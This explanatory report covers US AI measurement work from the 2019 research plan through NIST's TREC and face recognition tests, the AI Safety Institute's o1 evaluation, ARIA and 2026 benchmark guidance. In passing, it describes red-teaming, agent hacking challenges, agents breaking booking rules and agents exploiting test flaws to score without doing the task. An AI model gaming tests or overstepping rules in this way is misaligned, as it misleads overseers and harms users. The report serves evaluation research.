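# Benchmarks and testbeds for measuring AI: what the 2019 US research plan asked for and what followed

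## The 2019 request and the NIST programmes behind it, 1992–2019

AI measurement is the practice of running artificial intelligence systems on known tasks and recording how well they do, so that researchers, buyers and governments can compare one system with another or with a requirement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, does much of this work in the United States. Its work in the field began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification, and it has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021). In June 2019 the federal government published a research plan that called for benchmarks in more fields, secure places to test AI on data that the government cannot release, and wider participation in testing.

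The 2019 request appears in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, issued by the Select Committee on AI of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The committee brings together the heads of the agencies that do most AI research. Four months before the plan's release, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative and told agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets. The plan has eight strategies: long-term research, human–AI collaboration, ethical and legal questions, safety and security, shared datasets, measurement (Strategy 6), the workforce, and partnerships outside government. It recommends no regulation and sets no research agenda for any particular agency, so Strategy 6 describes a need without specifying who should meet it.

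A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. A metric is a quantity computed from a system's answers, such as an error rate. Ground truth is the set of answers that the scorer treats as correct. A testbed is a controlled environment, with data, tools and rules of access, for running and measuring systems. A standard is an agreed document that sets requirements or test methods so that different parties measure in the same way. In a face recognition test, for example, the ground truth is the record of who appears in each photograph, the metric is the share of wrong matches, and the benchmark is the photographs together with the scoring rule. A standard might prescribe how any laboratory should run such a test.

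### What Strategy 6 asked for

The 2019 plan calls for standard test methods and metrics across a broader range of fields. It proposes measuring accuracy, complexity, trust, risk and uncertainty, explainability (how far a person can follow why a system gave its answer), unintended bias, performance compared with humans, and economic impact. Accuracy is easy to measure once the correct answers are settled, because an error rate only requires counting mistakes. The plan gives no comparable method for trust or explainability.

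The difficulty with testbeds was access. Federal agencies hold large amounts of unique data, much of which they cannot distribute to outside researchers. The 2019 plan suggested that agencies set up secured environments where academic and industrial researchers could use the data without removing it. A researcher could then try a model on real operational records, and others could check the result in the same environment.

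Work on benchmarks and standards takes time and money, as the 2019 plan acknowledged, and organisations join when they see a benefit. The plan proposed creating that benefit through procurement. If agencies wrote AI standards into their requests for proposals, suppliers would have a commercial reason to help draft those standards and submit to the tests. The plan also called for users of AI to help shape the test problems, and said that any community benchmark must include a method for defining and assigning ground truth.

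Almost none of this was new in 2019. The passages on benchmarks, testbeds and participation appear nearly word for word in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) from NITRD, the federal programme for coordinating computing research. The changes in 2019 are mostly footnotes: test methods for rescue robots had become published standards, and a professional body had left a robotics competition. The government invited public comment before the revision and received nearly 50 responses, and no one asked it to drop any of the strategies. The repetition therefore shows that the drafters still thought the request valid, and the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) broadly reaffirmed it. The repetition is weak evidence about progress between 2016 and 2019,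 because nobody had rewritten those passages to assess it.

The plan's limited stocktaking is in a new opening to Strategy 6. It acknowledges that standards activity since 2016 had "outpaced the launch of new AI-focused benchmarks and evaluations", particularly on trustworthiness. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission had created a joint subcommittee on AI, and NIST staff were working on it. Existing benchmarks mostly measured how often an algorithm errs in a given application, or how fast hardware and software run, rather than trustworthiness. The plan's examples were MLPerf and DAWNBench, two recent benchmarks for machine learning. It is awkward for standards to come before benchmarks, because a fairness standard is of little use until somebody can measure fairness and check whether a product complies.

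Executive Order 13859 had also required NIST to write a plan for federal work on AI standards, which NIST delivered in August 2019. The plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), divides technical standards for AI into nine areas, from terminology and data to safety and risk management. At least some standards were already available in every area except trustworthiness, where all the work was still in progress. NIST warned that standards can come before there is enough technical understanding to support them. It also listed the tools needed alongside standards, including metrics, benchmarks and testbeds. Its examples of such tools came mainly from its own programmes, as they had in the research plan.

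### The Text Retrieval Conference

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992, tests methods for finding the documents that answer a request. In *TREC*, Voorhees (2007) traced it to discontent among researchers around 1990. Research groups used different data and measures, so nobody could consolidate their findings, and the available collections were so small that operators of commercial search systems doubted the results would apply to their systems. (The tests that founded the method, at Cranfield in England in the 1960s, used 1,400 documents.) In 1991 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency asked NIST to build a large test collection for one of the agency's projects, and NIST offered to organise a workshop around the collection as well.

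A round of TREC begins when the organisers release a set of documents and a set of "topics", written statements of what a searcher wants to know. Participants run their own systems and send NIST a ranked list of documents for each topic. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes the 1999 round, TREC-8, in detail. That round had 50 topics and about 525,000 documents from newspapers and government publications. A complete ground truth would have required human judges to make some 26 million decisions, one for each pairing of document and topic.

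TREC avoids this by pooling. For each topic, NIST takes the top 100 documents from each of a selection of the submitted lists, merges them and removes the duplicates. A human assessor then reads each document in the pool and marks it as relevant or not. Any document outside the pool counts as not relevant. In 1999, NIST drew the pools from 71 of the 129 submissions, and the assessors judged 86,830 documents, about a third of one per cent of the full task. Pooling assumes that search systems list the documents most likely to be relevant first, so the top of many different lists should contain most of the relevant ones.

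NIST uses the judgments to compute scores, such as the commonly used average precision. Precision at a given rank is the share of documents down to that rank that are relevant, and average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the relevant documents. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents and a system places them at ranks 1, 3 and 6. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 3 and 3/6 at rank 6, so the score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 = 0.72. A relevant document that the system never finds counts as zero in the average. The system's overall score is the mean over all topics.

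One objection is that this method may penalise a system for finding relevant documents that nobody judged. Suppose the document at rank 2 in this example was relevant, but no pooled system had retrieved it. The correct score would be 0.92, but the system would score 0.20 lower. A search method that no one had used when NIST built the pool would seem most likely to be penalised in this way.

Justin Zobel tested the danger in 1998. He scored each submission twice, first with the official judgments and then without the relevant documents that only it had contributed, as if it had not been part of the pool. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) report in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* that Zobel found that pooling missed many relevant documents, but that scores changed by an average of only 0.5% in one TREC collection and 2.2% in another. Changing the human assessor can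 shift scores by as much. The test is limited, however, because it can only simulate new systems using ones that had already taken part.

Voorhees and two colleagues closed part of that gap more than twenty years later with real newcomers. They ran three neural search models, of a type that did not exist in 1999, and two conventional baselines on the TREC-8 collection. They pooled the results with those of older submissions that had not contributed to the original pools, and had assessors judge the 3,842 documents that no one had judged before. Only 158 were relevant. They then ranked all 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the enlarged set. The two rankings were almost identical, with a Kendall's tau above 0.99 (1 means identical order). The result may not hold for every pooled collection, because the neural models were competitive but not the best of their day, and TREC-8 had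 unusually deep pools and several submissions in which people had searched by hand.

Buckley and colleagues had found a collection where pooling failed. It held about a million documents, and NIST could afford to pool only the top 55 from each list. Documents that contained the words of the topic's title filled the pools and crowded out relevant documents that used other words. One submission, built on a different principle, contributed 405 relevant documents that no other system had found. Without them its mean score would have dropped from 0.266 to 0.202. Pooling is therefore sound as long as the pools grow with the collection, which depends on the budget for human judges.

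The programme benefited research. Scores from different years are not comparable because each year has new documents and topics. But the developers of SMART, a long-running system, kept a frozen copy of every version they had entered in the first eight rounds and ran each one on all the collections. The latest version scored about twice as high as the earliest. Voorhees considered SMART representative of the field, since its results had tracked those of other participants each year. By 2007 almost 300 groups from more than 20 countries had taken part in the programme.

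### Face recognition

TREC makes its judgments public after a round so that anyone can reuse them. NIST's face recognition programme began in 1993 with the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) evaluation, which gave researchers a common set of photographs and test procedure, and it grew into the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Unlike TREC, the Vendor Test uses sequestered data, meaning test data that the evaluator keeps and developers never see, so they cannot tune their algorithms to it. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own premises and publishes the results.

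A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two such lists to produce a similarity score. The system declares a match when the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so neither is very informative without the other. A false non-match may keep someone out of their own phone until a second try, while a false match may let an impostor in or, in a search of police photographs, put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

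In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) used this set-up to test whether error rates vary with sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four government collections: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race, so for the other images the team used country of birth and compared only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

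False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor below 3. In the application photographs, false matches were most frequent among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least frequent among Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. The pattern for false non-matches changed with the photographs, so testing on a single collection could have led to the wrong conclusion. Black faces had the lowest rate in mugshots, which police take under standard conditions, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates in the lower-quality border photographs.

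Grother and colleagues objected that most academic studies compare false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate, which hides differences in false matches between groups. Real installations usually apply one threshold to everybody. If that threshold wrongly matches one pair in 10,000 in one group, it would wrongly match one pair in 100 in a group with a rate a hundred times higher.

The team did not look for causes, did not relate errors to skin tone, and used no images from the internet or surveillance cameras. The algorithms were prototypes, not necessarily finished products. In one-to-many searches, which look for one face in a database, some algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between demographic groups. NIST noted in its news release that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. The study could not set a pass mark because no one had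 ever formally specified how large a difference is tolerable in any use of biometrics.

It also showed how a benchmark influences the developers who enter it. NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one algorithms demographic results since 2017, but their main incentive was still to lower the overall false non-match rate. Grother and colleagues therefore planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates across groups. The programme continues under new names, which NIST introduced when it split identity tests from other kinds of face analysis. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the disparities remained. A month later, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026), NIST began to require new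 entrants to the one-to-many test to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching first.

The research plan counts the Vendor Test as a community benchmark, but the test also comes close to the secured testbed the plan called for. The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied photographs that they could not hand out, and outside developers still learned how their software performed on them. Unlike users of such a testbed, the developers received results but could not run their own experiments.

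### Rescue robots and the limit of the model

The plan's other main example was the set of standard test methods and metrics that NIST devised for robots that emergency services send into dangerous places. The tests cover abilities such as navigating unknown and difficult terrain. Repeated trials produce statistically significant results for each model, so buyers can compare models before choosing. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published the methods as standards, and the RoboCup Rescue competition uses versions of them to challenge researchers. This work had completed the whole sequence that Strategy 6 envisaged, from benchmark to standard to purchase.

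The tasks in these programmes suited measurement because each was narrow and had answers that somebody could check. Government files record who is in a photograph, and observers can see whether a robot crosses the rubble. Two readers may disagree about whether a document is relevant, but TREC has one assessor judge each topic and applies the same judgments to every system. NIST had no competing product, so competitors could accept its scores and agencies could trust it with their data. The 2019 plan added that participants gained training and test data they could not get elsewhere.

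The drafters criticised this same narrowness in 2016 and again in 2019, when they called the robot programmes "domain-specific" and asked for efforts like TREC and the Vendor Test in other areas of AI. A TREC collection does not help to test a face matcher, and each new field needs its own data, judges and participants. In 2021 NIST acknowledged that its evaluations had typically concentrated on accuracy and robustness. It did not believe that any single metric could meaningfully measure all of AI, nor did it expect to cover every application individually. It proposed to work on measurement methods in general and to build evaluations where the need was greatest.

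## New kinds of model and the US AI Safety Institute, 2020–2024

In the early 2020s, the systems that most needed measuring no longer fitted NIST's existing programmes. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes a reply to whatever a user types. The largest ones can translate, summarise, write software and answer questions on law or chemistry without separate training for each task. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues observed in *Branching Out* (2025) that AI testing had developed separately for different tasks, subjects and types of data.

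The answers were also harder to score. A tester can check a face matcher's answer against a government file, but a request for a week's meals has thousands of acceptable answers and many subtly bad ones. Testers must either have someone judge each reply or use multiple-choice questions, which few people ask in ordinary use. Outsiders also needed a company's agreement to test a new model before its release, because companies such as OpenAI kept their best models on their own computers and let others use them over the internet. Face recognition developers, by contrast, send NIST their software.

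### Benchmarks from universities and companies

Researchers at universities and companies built most of the tests for these models. GLUE, which Wang and colleagues released in 2018, combined nine language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers put the human score at about 87, and the best systems passed it in mid-2019. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor, systems stayed below the human score of 89.8 until January 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa passed it. MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 44% of them right that year, and GPT-4 got 86% in March 2023.

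HELM, which Liang and colleagues at Stanford University released in 2022, came closer to what the 2019 plan had called for. It tested 30 models on a common set of tasks and measured bias, robustness and efficiency as well as accuracy.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, scored 95% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH, according to *o1*, a results page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best score by any model is 98%. On Epoch AI's overall index, o1 has fallen from first of 86 models to 124th of 248, but almost none of that change shows in the MATH scores.

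The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI responded to saturation with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. In January 2025 the best score on the full set was 8% (Phan and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*). In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which may explain part of the rise. Even so, most of the room for improvement on the exam disappeared in 22 months, and a standards committee can easily take longer than that to agree on a test method.

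### Federal policy in 2023

In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any industry. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) lists its four functions as govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows the framework assigns responsibility for AI risks, asks the people involved what could go wrong, measures those risks and allocates resources to deal with them. The framework does not supply tests for measuring the risks or set a pass mark.

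The National Science and Technology Council updated the research plan in May 2023. The summary of Strategy 6 still called for a broad range of evaluation techniques, including standards and benchmarks, but these were now to draw on this framework and on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The public consultation received more than 60 responses, most of which raised ethics or safety. The council also added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration, and called for research into the validity, reliability and security of large general-purpose models.

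President Biden assigned some of the work in Strategy 6 to particular agencies in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on 30 October 2023. Under the order, NIST had to develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The Department of Energy had 270 days to produce and carry out a plan for evaluation tools and testbeds, ideally ones that could assess capabilities slightly beyond those of existing systems. The Department of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring companies developing the most powerful models to submit reports that included their red-teaming results.

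President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House told Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The Risk Management Framework did not depend on the order and remained in effect as voluntary guidance.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it inside NIST. A consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups followed in February 2024 to help write guidelines on subjects such as red-teaming and capability testing. It had more than 290 members by March 2026, according to NIST (2026). Participation is broad, but joining a consortium commits a company to much less than submitting its product to a test.

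In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI made separate voluntary agreements to let the institute examine major new models before and after release, and to work with it on research into risks. The institute then ran two tests with its British counterpart, UK AISI, the first on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second on OpenAI's o1.

### The joint test of o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 on cyber attacks, biology, and the development of software and AI. Each institute ran its own tests, and they gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1's release on 5 December 2024. They compared o1 with OpenAI's earlier o1-preview and GPT-4o, and with two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

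In many of the tests, o1 worked as an agent, meaning it took a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The program then turned the model's reply into a command, ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This process repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. Staff first tried the set-up on practice tasks and corrected faults in the prompts and environments. They then ran all the tests, made further corrections and ran every test again.

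The hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four competitions. The UK institute used 15 public challenges and 32 private ones, partly because public challenges may have appeared in a model's training data. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge, and the scores below count a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

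| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (100% = best human result) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning tasks | UK | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

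(The technical report's opening summary gives o1 46% at apprentice level, but its results section and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%.)

Cybench was the only benchmark on which o1 showed a clear gain. Its lead of ten percentage points amounts to four of the 40 challenges, and the standard error on each score was about eight points. But o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. None of the five models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

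For biology, the US institute used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark of practical research tasks with a baseline from PhD-level experts. It avoided textbook questions because models already scored near expert level on many such benchmarks, so a slightly higher score would be little evidence about risk. o1 did worse than the experts on four of the five sets and about as well on the fifth, which asked about tables in research papers. Access to software for analysing DNA improved its answers to questions about sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

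The US testers also rewrote some of the DNA questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell. The model had probably got some of the multiple-choice questions right by eliminating wrong options, but exact marking was also harsh. In one case o1 answered 380 instead of 379, though a biologist might find that answer nearly as useful as the correct one.

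The institutes noted that they had tested an early version of o1, which had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. They had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human worker would have cost, so a determined user might get more out of the model. The error margins did not account for changes in the agent's design, which could also alter the scores. The institutes declined to judge whether o1 was safe to release. They wanted studies of uplift, meaning how much access to an AI system changes what people can accomplish, because a multiple-choice score cannot show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

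OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), its safety report for the launch, mentioned the government tests but left out their findings. NIST published the findings on 18 December, 13 days after the release.

### ARIA, GenAI and Dioptra

Other parts of NIST were looking for ways to score open-ended answers. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing for the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Model testing uses a fixed script of questions to check whether an application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they would in ordinary life and then fill in a questionnaire. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* calls this a "three-level testbed", but the testbed had no restricted government data for outside researchers to use. Developers gave NIST remote access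 to their applications, and NIST ran the tests.

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025). The three scenarios were harmless substitutes for more serious risks. In one, an application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. In the others, a meal planner had to respect dietary restrictions, and a travel planner had to avoid inventing facts, which red teamers might test by trying to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

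Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations and often found the rules hard to apply. In one set of judgments on whether an application had broken the rules, NIST (2025) counted 185 "yes" answers, 445 "no" and 111 "unable to determine". As in TREC, the ground truth depended on human judgment.

NIST combined annotations and questionnaires into a risk score from 0 to 10. It averaged the answers within each level of testing and took the worst of the three levels as the overall score. Of three example applications, the travel one scored 2.88, the television one 4.29 and the meal planner 6.30. The meal planner's poor score came entirely from the scripted questions. Its field testers were fairly content, and their questionnaires gave a score of only 2.03. The sample was small, and Greenberg and colleagues suggested that users may have missed faults that annotators caught, that the model may have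 handled scripted questions badly, or that the script may not have resembled real use. They did not rank the models, because the scores did not yet account for measurement uncertainty. Stilted dialogue, superfluous information and broken rules recurred in all three.

The NIST GenAI challenge stayed closer to the older programmes. In the pilot, which began in April 2024, some teams entered generators that summarised sets of articles, and others entered detectors to distinguish those summaries from human ones. NIST knew who or what had written each summary, so it had reliable answers for scoring the detectors. The main metric was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

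Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, found that some generators could fool most detectors and that some detectors caught nearly every generator. In one pairing the AUC was 0.008, meaning the detector nearly always rated the human summaries as more machine-like than the generated ones. Even a detector with a high AUC, which ranks most machine texts above human ones, may give the human texts high scores, and anyone who read those scores as probabilities would wrongly accuse many writers. Detectors seemed to improve over three rounds, though each round used different test data. Eleven outside teams entered detectors in the first round and six in the third. The pilot covered only summaries and left out text that people and AI had written together.

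Dioptra, which NIST re-released in July 2024, is free software for testing how well AI models withstand attacks. For instance, a user can alter the images given to a classifier and measure how far its accuracy drops. Anyone can download Dioptra and run repeatable experiments on their own computers. It provides the tools of a testbed, but users must supply their own models and data.

### From AISI to CAISI

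According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He argued that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. The centre would be industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and would focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American products.

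Critics feared that the government would stop looking for harms outside national security. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST's revised agreement for consortium members no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and included a request to help reduce "ideological bias". A researcher at an organisation working with the institute told the magazine that discriminatory algorithms could go unchecked as a result. The worry gained some support in July 2025, when the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework. In March 2026 NIST still listed that revision as upcoming work.

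The institute's testing largely continued under its new name, CAISI. It kept its agreements with leading developers and still evaluated models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. It also took on studies of Chinese models and guidance on how to run benchmarks. By March 2026 its stated priorities also included spreading the use of AI through the American economy and promoting American AI abroad. Those aims give CAISI some reason to want American models to do well in its tests, a stake that NIST did not have in its older programmes.

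## What a benchmark score establishes, 2025–2026

CAISI published draft guidance on running benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which a computer marks a model's answers, often with another language model as the judge. In the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST, 2026), CAISI observed that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation were only beginning to emerge. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems.

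The draft divides an evaluation into three stages. Evaluators first define their objectives and select benchmarks that meet them. They then design the test protocol, write the code, run the tests, track the results and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse the results statistically, share the details and data, and report their claims with suitable qualifications.

These practices can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes scores comparable, but a prompt that suits one model may lead an evaluator to underestimate another. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always marking answers in the same way but adapting the prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. The network's members are nine countries, including the United States, and the European Union. It based this guidance on AI 800-2,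 and in July 2026 it was still citing the January draft.

NIST acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, though they are useful when time, expertise or money is short. Guidance on automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments that need an expert's judgment, studies of how a model tends to behave, or studies of uplift. The network also warned that automation can lead evaluators to focus on whatever a computer can easily score. An agent may exploit a flaw in a test and score well without doing the task, so evaluators should read records of the runs as well as the total scores.

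In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and 17 other organisations asked NIST to add tests for discrimination, along with human review, red-teaming and field testing in areas such as housing and lending. The alliance had used automated scoring to check whether language models steered homebuyers by race. Its staff found invented facts and faulty prompts only when they reviewed the raw data by hand.

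### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Even when a test is well run, its score can be read as an estimate of either of two quantities, which evaluators often report as one. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of questions the benchmark is meant to represent. A buyer usually cares about generalized accuracy, because the buyer's own questions are not on the test.

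The two can have similar values but very different margins of error. In an invented example, a benchmark has 198 questions. A model always solves 150 of them, always fails 31 and solves each of the other 17 half the time, so its expected score is (150 + 8.5)/198, or about 80%. The evaluator asks the model each question once.

The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from the 17 questions that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the standard error of the score is √(17 × 0.25)/198, or 1.04 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For generalized accuracy, the 198 questions are a sample, and another sample might have contained more questions that the model fails, so the standard error rises to √(0.80 × 0.20/198), or 2.84 points.

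| 95% margin, in percentage points | One run per question | Five runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±2.0 | ±0.9 |
| Generalized accuracy | ±5.6 | ±5.3 |

Repeating the same questions cannot replace asking more of them. With unlimited runs of the original 198 questions, the margin for generalized accuracy would still be about ±5.2. Asking the model 792 similar questions once each would cut the margin to about ±2.8 and require fewer answers than five runs of the original set, which take 990.

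Evaluators who adjust their prompts until a model does well should not report a score on the questions they used to adjust them. As a rough starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for the final test. On a 198-question benchmark, that leaves 40 to 59 questions, and the margin for generalized accuracy grows to between ±10 and ±12 points.

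Comparing two models on the same questions calls for a paired analysis, which looks at the difference between their results on each question. Suppose model A solves 158 of the 198 questions and model B solves 150. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, A's lead is 4.0 points with a margin of ±8.2, so the lead could easily be chance. But suppose A solves ten questions that B fails, B solves two that A fails, and they have the same result on the other 186. A paired analysis then narrows the margin to ±3.4, because questions that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise.

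Pairing does not make a very small sample reliable. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 and the next best model had different results on four Cybench challenges, and o1 did better on all four. If the two models were equally good, one of them would do better on all four by chance one time in eight.

### The statistical model in AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues also demonstrated a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that is well established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. For answers that are either right or wrong, a simple version is:

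log(p / (1 − p)) = model ability + question effect

Here p is the probability that a given model solves a given question, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of success. The question effect is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question whose effect is 0, and a 27% chance on one whose effect is −2. Statisticians call the method "mixed" because it estimates an ability for each model but treats the question effects as random draws from a wider population. Averaging p over that population gives the model's generalized accuracy.

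The gain in precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple version assumes, for instance, that a question that is hard for one model is equally hard for the others. The data provide some ways to check assumptions about the questions, but no formula can correct for a benchmark whose questions do not resemble the ones that matter to the user.

The NIST team tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (tests in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower margins, according to NIST's summary of the study, *New Report* (2026). The team also examined the common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions.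 This is valid for generalized accuracy but gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, nearly three times too wide in the invented example above.

Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A model can therefore be reliably better on a particular test without good evidence that it is better at that kind of question. Anyone who buys a model because of a narrow lead on a public ranking may be paying for an advantage that is limited to that test.

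The GLMM also estimates how hard each question is for the models. Chemistry questions were harder for them than physics or biology questions. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. Questions labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates or suitable for experts had nearly the same median difficulty. NIST suggested that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Human difficulty was a better guide in Cybench, where it was based on the time human teams had taken rather than on a question writer's opinion. In 2024, no model solved the challenges that had taken those teams longest.

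A set of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other asking whether a logical argument is valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question, but less across repeated attempts at the same question, than results on the logic problems. A developer could study the table questions that a model keeps failing, but errors that come and go are harder to trace.

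### Accuracy and reliability

Inconsistent answers matter more when a model acts as an agent. An assistant that issues refunds correctly 80% of the time might always fail on one type of booking, in which case a company can send those bookings to a person. Another assistant with the same accuracy score might have a one-in-five chance of failing on any booking, and then the company has to check all of them.

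Researchers made this objection in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They welcomed the draft's structure but argued that current benchmark evaluations measure almost only accuracy, although NIST's own Risk Management Framework makes "valid and reliable" the basis of trustworthy AI. They cited evidence from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues later published the study, with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and defined twelve metrics.

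Consistency means getting the same result when the same task is repeated. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The team averaged this over all tasks. The model in the 198-question example would score 0.91. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would have the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.36. Other metrics compare the agent's steps and resource use across runs.

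Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The team reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the data format. To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. The main metric is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that is 90% confident has a squared gap of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

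The safety score combines how often an agent breaks rules, for example by changing a booking without authorisation, with how serious the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues left it out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

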